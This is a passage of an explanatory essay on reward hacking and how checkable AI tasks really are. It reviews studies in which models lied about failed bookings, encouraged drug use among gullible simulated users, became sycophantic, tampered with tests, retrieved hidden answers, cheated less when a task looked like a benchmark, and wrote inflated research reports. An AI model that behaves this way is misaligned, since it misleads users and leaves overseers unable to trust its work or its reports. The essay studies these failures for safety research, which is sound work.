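The critics did not retrain the programming model, but they found that its training code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The second limit may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Even so, the critics would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result, which is now the stronger part of the original study.

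The original researchers replied that the missing information was intentional. People with little time cannot read a long article to check every answer, so a reward model without the passage imitates a realistic rater. They added that popular training software often cuts long texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. Such raters exist, but the original paper did not mention either restriction and presented its method as standard practice. The reward model also had less information than the human raters in the same study, who had three minutes with the passage, while the reward model did not have the passage at all.

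The repair supports the claim that rewarding appearances is harmless on checkable tasks, because correctness rose along with the reward once the reward model had access to the facts. An additional run by Wen and colleagues also supports the claim. When they trained models directly on correctness, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled raters far less often.

The same evidence also limits the claim. The questions were of the same kind in the broken and the repaired runs, and a patient reader could have checked them in either. But this didn't help the model when the program that computed its reward wasn't given the story. For training purposes, a task is checkable only if the reward uses the information needed to check it.

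### Users as raters

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They write that this has already happened in products trained on users' own reactions, and they distinguish such training from using paid raters.

A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might do with that information. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

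In one setting, a user asks the assistant to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking software returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book. Claiming success is deceptive inflation, for much the same reason as in the installation example. A user who is falsely told that a flight is booked will discover the truth at the airport, long after giving the rating.

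In another setting, users wanted support for harmful behavior, such as taking drugs. At first all of them rewarded encouragement, and the model learned to provide it. The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way and described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage that 2% and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the problem.

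Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding conventional safety examples had little effect on the harmful encouragement, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead became better at discouraging users from making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter often didn't flag this as a problem.

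No real people took part, and the researchers consider their simulated feedback plausible only for certain minorities of users. The results therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how common the feedback is. They still pose a problem for the claim about checkable tasks, because any outside reader could see that encouraging someone to take drugs is bad advice, but the reward came from a simulated user who wanted to hear it.

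Experiments with real users have found milder effects. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Meta's chatbot, whose users mark about 0.1% of replies with a heart. They trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on predicted hearts increased actual hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large increased them by 28%.

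Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more cheerful. Users often give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and when the researchers pushed training too far, the model repeatedly closed with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The heart-predicting model also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom give hearts for them. Han and colleagues limited these effects by balancing the three rewards. Hearts do carry useful information, because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the chatbot, but people can also return to a chatbot that gives pleasant, bad advice.

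*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured both satisfaction and misleading language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies received the top rating, an increase of 48% over the baseline. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

One possible remedy is to delay the rating until the user knows the outcome. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the result of a chatbot's advice, such as whether a product the user bought meets their needs, before asking for the rating. This reduces the reward for raising false hopes. The method gives the rater some of the missing information, as the repaired reading experiment did for the reward model, but the simulation has to predict the outcome correctly.

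### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

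The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It notes that user ratings can favor agreeable replies, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings alone contributed. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

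Before the release, the model had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

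The problem became clear soon after the rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. As the optimistic view of checkable tasks would predict, people could recognize the fault, and the company reversed it within days. But many people had already used the model, some of them for deeply personal advice, and restoring an older model does not undo the harm from an impulsive decision. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems of this kind even when user trials look good.

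## Software tests and machine-checked proofs

People often name software and mathematics as work that anyone can verify, because flattery and time pressure don't affect a computer that runs tests. A computer can run a program on thousands of inputs in seconds, and a proof checker can check a proof too long for anyone to read, but a person still has to specify the right thing to check.

### From a request to a reward

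Suppose an online shop asks an AI model for a function that calculates what a customer pays. Orders over $100 get 10% off, but the discount does not apply to gift cards. Turning this request into a reward takes four steps.

1. A person writes the request in English.
2. A person or another model writes tests, each of which pairs an input with the expected output. One test expects a $50 order to cost $50, and another expects a $200 order to cost $180.
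3. The model writes the function, often running some of the tests as it works.
4. A testing program runs the finished function on every test input. The reward is 1 if all the outputs match and 0 otherwise.

The last step doesn't use the English request. A function that takes 10% off gift cards passes both tests and gets the full reward, because nobody wrote a test for gift cards. Programmers call this thin coverage. A third test could cover gift cards, but a real shop also has refunds, foreign currencies and orders of exactly $100, and whoever writes the tests has to think of them all.

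Tests can also fail to match the request. In the Qwen Team's training data, the tests come from repairs that project maintainers accepted, and the maintainers may have settled important details out of the model's view. *The Verification Horizon* mentions requests of only a few words, requests that refer to private discussions, tests of features unrelated to the request, and tests that expect a typo in the output. Such faults are common. In a 2024 OpenAI review cited in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), annotators examined a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real software repairs. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

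A specification gap is the difference between what a test requires and what the person wanted. A test that rejects valid work because of this gap can also encourage bad work. If a test's expected output contains a typo, a model that spells the word correctly scores 0. Only attempts that guess the expected output or find it somewhere score 1, so training encourages models to guess it or search for it.

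The Qwen Team built an AI agent to filter out such tasks. The agent explores the software, reads the tests, and judges whether the request is clear and whether the tests fit it. When it could also see the accepted repair, it scored about 91 out of 100 for judging clarity and 81 for judging the tests, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third. The team also found that faulty tasks were much more common among those that no attempt had solved, so some tasks seem hard only because they are faulty.

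Finally, a model can pass the tests without doing the task. It might interfere with the tests, store the expected answers, or copy a published repair. The Qwen Team reviewed its model's training attempts after blocking several known shortcuts. Overall, 60% of attempts passed, compared with 41% of those that tampered with the testing machinery and 72% of those that retrieved a published solution. Retrieval occurred in only 4.3% of attempts, but training could make it more common because it reinforces attempts that pass.

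### When features have to work together

How much can a test suite miss? Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see and run one set of tests, which exercised each feature separately. A hidden set combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might select rows, join two tables and group the results in separate steps, while a hidden test did all three in one query. The written request called for such combinations, and for every task the researchers had a reference program that passed both sets. They measured

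gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used. They passed far fewer of the hidden tests, especially on large programs. The gap between the two pass rates at the 90th percentile (exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs) grew by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Giving the agents more rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap.

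Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, but it also includes honest failure. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, which is plainly a hack. An agent that tries to build a real database and cannot get its parts to work together will also pass the simple tests and fail the combined ones. A developer would want to know which happened, but a reward based on the visible tests is the same in both cases.

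### The Qwen Team's demands on a check

The Qwen Team wants a check to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable check is cheap enough to run on every training attempt. A faithful one reflects most of what the person wanted, and a robust one stays accurate on unusual work and as the model in training gets stronger. According to the team, most existing checks meet only two of these demands. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but measure only a small part of what people want. AI judges are scalable and faithful, but a stronger model learns to exploit them. Expert reviewers are faithful and robust but too expensive to use at scale. Calling experts faithful and robust assumes that they have enough time, which the student raters with ten minutes per program did not.

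The team studied four ways to set the reward, moving from narrow tasks to open-ended ones.

| Kind of work | Source of the reward | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing existing software | Tests | Thin coverage, mismatched tests and shortcuts |
| Building web pages | An AI judge that operates the page in a browser | It can try only some of the things a visitor might do |
| Helping engineers with daily work | The engineers' replies, interpreted by an AI model | Few replies express a clear opinion |
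| Building whole systems | An AI agent that inspects and tries out the finished code | Its verdict is only approximate |

For web pages, the team first used an AI judge that read the code and looked at screenshots. This judge ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons, and training depends on individual scores. Models trained with such judges learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores. When the judge based its scores on clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the working page, code length stayed stable and the pages scored higher on held-out tasks.

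The engineers' replies came from about 125,000 working sessions inside the company. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive, since satisfied people usually move on to the next job. The model that interpreted the replies also had to record whether a complaint was fair. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them. For whole systems, the team used the AI evaluator to choose training examples, which worked better than choosing them at random.

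For the software repairs, the team added a monitor that read the full record of each attempt, including commands, network use and edited files, and reduced the reward when it detected a suspicious pattern. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer searched recent attempts for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests with a shortcut the monitor detected fell from 28.57% to 0.56%. The share that passed without triggering the monitor rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

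The two shares add up to the ordinary test score, which was 68.79% without monitoring and 61.09% with it. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the unmonitored model, although more than 40% of its passes involved a recognized shortcut.

Two details weaken the result somewhat. The paper's introduction credits the quality filter and the monitor together, but the figures come from comparing training with and without the monitor. The monitor was also used to determine which passes are clean, so any shortcut it misses counts as honest work. The true improvement could be smaller, particularly since training with the monitor penalized only the shortcuts on its list.

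### Tasks that only cheating can pass

A passing score doesn't normally show how the model got it. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the request, so that a model could pass only by cheating. One version had a single wrong expected answer, and the other had two tests that required different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

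GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software repairs with one wrong answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong answer, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. These models are now old, but the study also measured which conditions encourage cheating:

- With looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of the short problems with contradictory tests. With the strictest instructions it cheated on 1%. On software repairs, stricter instructions reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%.
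- An option to flag the task for a human reduced GPT-5's cheating on repairs with contradictory tests from 54% to 9%, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but the models then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.
- Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average success rate on solvable repairs from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

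AI companies now run similar tests before releasing models. The table gives Anthropic's results on impossible coding tasks, as reported by two secondary sources: the website allthings.how and *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of a 2026 system card.

| Model | Cheating rate by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
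| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples, according to *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026).

Cheating that earns a reward is much rarer in actual training, where most tasks have an honest solution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in about 0.06% of episodes in a large family of coding environments, a model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task's own materials and was rewarded for it. The rate for earlier models was 0.12% to 0.44%. Attempts were far more common, and a classifier flagged them in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in the environments that the recent models shared. Even at 0.06%, a million episodes would include 600 rewarded cheats.

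The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more. Rogero cites a report by the coding software company Cursor, which found that stronger models cheated more, except in the GPT series. Zhong and colleagues found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller gaps. METR, which tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on the same set of software tasks.

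The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A stronger model is better at making the parts of a program work together, which reduces the gap in *SpecBench* even if its tendency to cheat stays the same. On an impossible task, greater skill can only help a model cheat. Developers also train against cheating to different degrees, which can matter more than general ability.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a benchmark designed to tempt models into shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 had the next lowest rate, about 30%. But in one environment, adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these findings very tentative.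 If they hold up, a low cheating rate on a recognizable test is weaker evidence than it used to be of how a model behaves in ordinary work.

### Does the cheating refute the claim?

People who reject the claim that rewarding appearances is harmless on checkable tasks can find plenty of evidence in software. Software is among the easiest kinds of useful work to check, and a programmer who read the record of an attempt could usually recognize a copied repair or a tampered test, yet training rewarded both. When Anthropic audited the environments in which it trains models to operate a computer's screen and mouse, it found that about half of them encouraged hacking or made it possible.

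A defender of the claim can answer that people found and fixed these faults. The Qwen Team's monitor nearly eliminated the shortcuts it could recognize, and Anthropic removed the faulty environments from future training until it could improve them. Whether a task is checkable also depends on the check used. Tests often accepted bad repairs, so repairs were hard to check with tests alone. Adding a monitor made the same repairs easier to check, and the harm decreased, as the claim predicts.

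This defense is reasonable, but it means that developers learn whether they can check a task only after training has gone wrong. Anthropic had tested its environments for exploits before using them, so it had good reason to think that it could check the work. It missed these exploits because it had tested with older, less capable models that couldn't find them, and because it hadn't retested old environments after improving its procedure. It has since found that weaker models can find more of the exploits with more computing time and better instructions, so developers may be able to catch more of these faults before training.

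Thorough checks also take a lot of work. For the 69 tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and the researchers attacked their own grading programs. Several attacks earned full credit before the researchers fixed the graders. One made a piece of code appear 194 times faster, while the genuine solution made it 38 times faster. Training needs far more than 69 tasks, and few developers could give each one this much attention.

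The successful fixes are a selective record too, because hacks that nobody notices go unreported. When Zhong and colleagues asked AI monitors to find known cheating, the monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software repairs. The Qwen Team considers reward hacking an inevitable result of continued training on an imperfect measure, and concludes that checks must keep improving along with the model. Its own experiment fits that view better than either extreme, since the model did cheat on tasks that people could have checked, and the cheating became rare while somebody kept looking for it.

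### What Lean guarantees

Mathematics has a much stronger check. People and AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs in a programming language called Lean. A small program within Lean, the kernel, checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier steps, definitions and a few basic assumptions called axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from those axioms, and nobody has to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it. A proof could rely on an extra axiom or leave a step unfinished, but Lean can list every such assumption. Otherwise, the kernel would accept an invalid proof only if there were a bug in the kernel or in the computer running it.

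Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much reading a machine-checked proof can save. It states that for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any whole number n greater than 2, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Andrew Wiles's proof ran to more than a hundred pages and relied on much earlier work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the two models formalized a proof in 30 hours. Because the kernel checks the proof, a reader who wants to know whether a formal proof establishes the theorem only has to compare one line of code with the statement above and make sure that the symbols have their usual meanings.

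The comparison between the line of code and the sentence is the part that Lean cannot do. Suppose a charity uses a program to approve payments and wants a proof that spending never exceeds the budget. A model offers this statement about any two natural numbers, budget and spent:

budget − spent ≥ 0

It looks right, and Lean accepts a one-line proof. But the natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines a smaller natural number minus a larger one as 0. With a budget of 100 and spending of 140, Lean calculates 100 − 140 = 0, and 0 ≥ 0 is true. The statement is true for every possible budget and every amount of spending, so its proof reveals nothing about the charity's program. The charity needed this statement instead:

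spent ≤ budget

Lean will not accept a proof of this for arbitrary numbers, because 140 ≤ 100, for example, is false. Somebody would have to prove it from how the program approves payments, which is the work the charity wanted done.

The same rule can make a true statement false. In ordinary arithmetic, a − b + b always equals a, but with natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 + 5 becomes 0 + 5, which is 5. This kind of mistake is usually less dangerous, because nobody can find a proof and the author will look for the reason. The author gets no such warning when a statement is too weak or its conditions contradict each other, because it can still be proved. For example, Lean will accept any conclusion about whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5, because there are none.

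Who writes the statement therefore matters for training. If a mathematician writes a correct statement in advance, acceptance by Lean comes close to a perfect reward, and the claim about checkable tasks is most convincing. But if the model writes both the statement and the proof, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to write a statement that is simple to prove.

### Checking hundreds of proofs

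On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. With so many attempts, even a slightly unreliable check would let through many errors. If it accepted 1% of wrong solutions to the other 3,600 or so problems, about 36 false results would appear among the successes.

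Now suppose that 45% of the papers, or 180, come with proofs that Lean has accepted. For these, mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the formal statements match the ones in the papers. For the other 220, they have to follow the arguments themselves.

Even a wrong plus or minus sign can survive in a paper with a formal proof. Lean rejects a proof that depends on a wrong sign in one of its steps. But if the wrong sign is in the statement being proved, and the statement is still true, Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

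### Proofs about programs

Proofs can also replace tests for software. A test tries one input, while a proof can cover all of them. There are about 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, too many to test one by one. *The Verification Horizon* cites Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result about halting programs, as independent support for its pessimism. The theorem implies that no method can determine for every program whether it behaves as intended, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program does.

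It is hard to state what "as intended" means. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses Dafny, a programming language whose checker tries to prove automatically that a program meets a specification, a formal description of its behavior. In one example, a program should return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, a program that returns 3 satisfies it. Requiring the result to be at least b as well would exclude 3 but still allow 1,000. A complete specification must also require the result to be one of the two numbers.

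Experts make such mistakes too. In one Dafny collection that people had been using as an answer key, an earlier analysis found that 10% of the expert-written specifications were wrong, and Zeng, Che and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

To catch weak specifications, the researchers also have Dafny prove the reverse, that any result the specification allows is the one the program returns. The weak specification for the larger number fails this test because it allows many results and the program returns only one. But the test cannot detect a mistake that the program and the specification share. If both are written for the smaller number instead of the larger, they pass. The researchers therefore also translate the specification back into English for the user to confirm, so the last part of the check still depends on a human. The test is also too strict for some tasks.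 A request for any school timetable without clashes has many correct answers, and a good specification would fail the test because it should allow all of them.

One way around the problem is to prove only properties that are desirable in almost every program and have a standard definition, such as never reading memory that belongs to another part of the program. Proving that a whole program does what it should can take far more work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years.

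A narrower proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It would not cover larger inputs or show that the program's results are correct. The online shop could have such a proof for its pricing function and still take 10% off gift cards.

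## How much work is hard to check

A shopkeeper can check whether a pricing function discounts gift cards by putting one in the basket and looking at the total. Plenty of other work can't be tested so quickly. A business plan may take years to succeed or fail, and two experts can disagree about whether a research proposal is good. If such work is only a small share of what people want from AI systems, the gap between what raters see and what happens might be a limited problem.

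Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of work that is hard to check, and no single figure could be right. The share falls when people spend more time checking or are willing to wait for results. For example, an accountant can verify the small-business accounts in 60 hours but not in 20 minutes. The share rises if people insist that experts agree. It also depends on the unit used to count work, since a ten-minute decision can matter more than a month of programming.

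### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a 2024 essay, Leike distinguished crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, build on his distinction. Experts reliably agree on whether somebody has completed a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success, so reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Many tasks fall in between.

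A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of colored dots make a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can see whether a picture shows one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore use a separate term, "hard to supervise", for fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous ether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. Physicists abandoned the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

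The word "systematically" matters because a large enough panel will usually reach the right verdict if its judges make unrelated mistakes. Adding judges doesn't help when most of them share the same mistake, as the physicists did.

*Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), a two-part essay on measuring AI abilities, uses "fuzzy" differently. It calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, so by its definition spotting a bus is not fuzzy at all.

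A task can have a clear standard and still take a long time to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer often takes as much work as finding it. Checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes one sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

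The table places ten tasks on these scales.

| Task | Do experts agree on what success is? | Time to check one attempt | Quality of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a sudoku | Yes | Seconds | Almost always right |
| Saying whether a picture shows a bus | Yes, though nobody can define it exactly | A glance | Almost always right |
| Building a website like Instagram | Mostly | Minutes for the visible features | Good for visible features, poor for security |
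| Keeping a small firm's monthly accounts | Yes | 60 hours | Good after 60 hours, poor after twenty minutes |
| Writing a factual essay | Yes, about the facts | Often longer than writing it | Good if somebody looks up every fact |
| Proposing a new diet | Broadly | Years | Good after a large trial, poor before |
| Planning a business strategy | Broadly | Years | Uncertain, because profits also depend on luck |
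| Choosing the better of two research proposals | Often not | Minutes to read, months or years to try both | Poor after a short reading |
| Defending a position in philosophy | No | No test ever settles it | Disputed |
| Judging whether a powerful new AI model is safe to release | Partly | No safe direct test | Unknown before release |

Counting tasks is awkward because one job can have some properties that anybody can check and others that need an expert or a long search. The website row is an example. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether such a site works properly. A layperson can check the buttons and the photographs, but clicking through every page will not reveal whether a stranger can read private messages.

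Waiting helps people check some tasks in the lower half of the table, but it has limited use in training. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) notes in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* that a business strategy eventually makes money or doesn't. A developer who used that result as a reward would wait a long time for each score and have few scores to learn from.

### Verifier's law

Wei proposes a general rule, which he calls verifier's law: the easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He lists five properties that make a task suitable for training:

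1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. A check takes a few seconds.
3. Many checks can run at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions by quality and does not merely pass or fail them.

One problem that has all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, works on such problems by proposing solutions, scoring them and building on the best. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem with these properties within a few years.

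Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have solved most of them. Events since 2025 have mostly supported his claim, particularly in mathematics. But Wei observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would be hard to popularize. Results on popular benchmarks therefore show that AI systems learn checkable tasks quickly, but they don't measure how much of people's work is checkable.

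*Benchmarking Real Work* makes a similar complaint about tests that measure the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Its author thinks all existing evaluations include too few fuzzy tasks, which makes the systems look more capable than they are. Testers at METR have trouble even with the tasks closest to their own field. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

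People can move a task up the scale by doing some of the checking work in advance. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a thorough set of tests for a programming problem. If the preparation takes F hours, each check then takes c hours, and people use the check on N attempts, the time per attempt is

F/N + c.

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours writing tests that run in one second. Over 10,000 attempts during training, checking takes about eight seconds per attempt, including the time spent writing the tests. For a customer who wants one program written once, it would take the whole 20 hours. The same kind of task can therefore take far less time per attempt to check in training than in ordinary use, where most requests arrive only once.

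AI systems might make one-off checks easier. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that documents will come with a checklist showing which properties several AI models have confirmed. He expects the practice to spread from programming and mathematics to all other knowledge work as the models get better at checking. His sample checklist covers accurate facts, consistent logic, readable writing and a novel central idea. Looking up facts is mostly slow work that a model can do quickly, but experts often disagree about whether an idea is new and worthwhile.

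### How often experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an Anthropic experiment, measured that disagreement for proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with one of the others. They had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, and another hour for discussion.

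The experimenters checked whether one researcher's preference between two proposals was shared by the researchers in the other discussion pair. People who guessed would agree half the time.

Agreement is easier to interpret with a simple model. Suppose that one proposal really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability

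p² + (1 − p)².

Solving this for p gives the last column of the table.

| Preferences | Agreement | Accuracy implied by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | No better than guessing |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Pairs in the final benchmark | 77% | 87% |

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it did where researchers ended up strongly confident, which happened in 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion (18%). Experts given about ten minutes per proposal therefore had a usable opinion on fewer than one comparison in five, which is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much of a particular task is hard to check.

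The figure would probably be higher in other conditions. A single model wrote all the proposals, so many of them may have been similar in quality. The researchers would surely also have done better with a day for each proposal. The sample is also small.

Expert judgment can still be useful when agreement is low. If each expert is right 62% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote of five is right about 72% of the time, and a vote of 25 about 90%. Anyone who could afford 25 experts could then check a choice between proposals. But if the experts share a bias, they will agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and a vote of 25 will be little more accurate than one expert. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell which case applies.

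AI judges did worse than people on the final benchmark. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model clearly beat chance. When the experimenters reversed the order of two proposals, the models' stated probabilities changed by as much as 25 percentage points. A checklist like Cunningham's would deserve little trust on this kind of question, at least with mid-2026 models.

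Ordinary office work seems to fall between programming and choosing research directions in how hard it is to check. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Graders used a rubric, a list of things that good work should include, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Grading took more work than it does for most benchmarks. A rubric splits a vague task into more specific ones, but like a test suite, it can leave out things its author forgot to list.

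Some work is hard to check only because the worker kept poor records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research, mostly in computing. Although 83% had public code, only 38% came with the random seeds or activity logs needed to reproduce a run. The same share had a documented method for checking that a finding was new, though the people classifying the papers agreed less on that question. Publishing a random seed takes almost no effort, so this kind of work could quickly become easier to check. But reproducing a run confirms only that the program gives the reported numbers, and a reader would still have to decide whether those numbers support the conclusion.

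### Bad work and work that nobody can judge

Much of the evidence about open-ended research concerns how well AI systems do it, not whether people can judge the results. An AI system may do badly on a task that people can judge easily, or do well on one that nobody can judge.

People recognized bad work in Epoch AI's October test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for post-training, the training that follows learning to predict text. The researchers compared the results with a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI system had seen the paper that introduced that technique. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its method slowing training down and excluded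 improper gains. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models stopped making progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, and the records show that they recognized this would inflate their scores. If ten runs of a useless method differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical run. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' mechanisms in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work the models had drawn on.

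Owen and Bye conclude that people would need to check all of the AI systems' research carefully, which makes the systems less useful. The write-ups alone could easily have misled a reader. The researchers found the problems because they also had the complete records, a numerical measure and a successful human method for comparison. A scientist working on a new problem would normally have the records and perhaps the measure, but no successful method to compare against.

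A second study relied on people who already knew the problem well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents work on the research question of an unpublished study. Peter Kirgis and colleagues tried this with two studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

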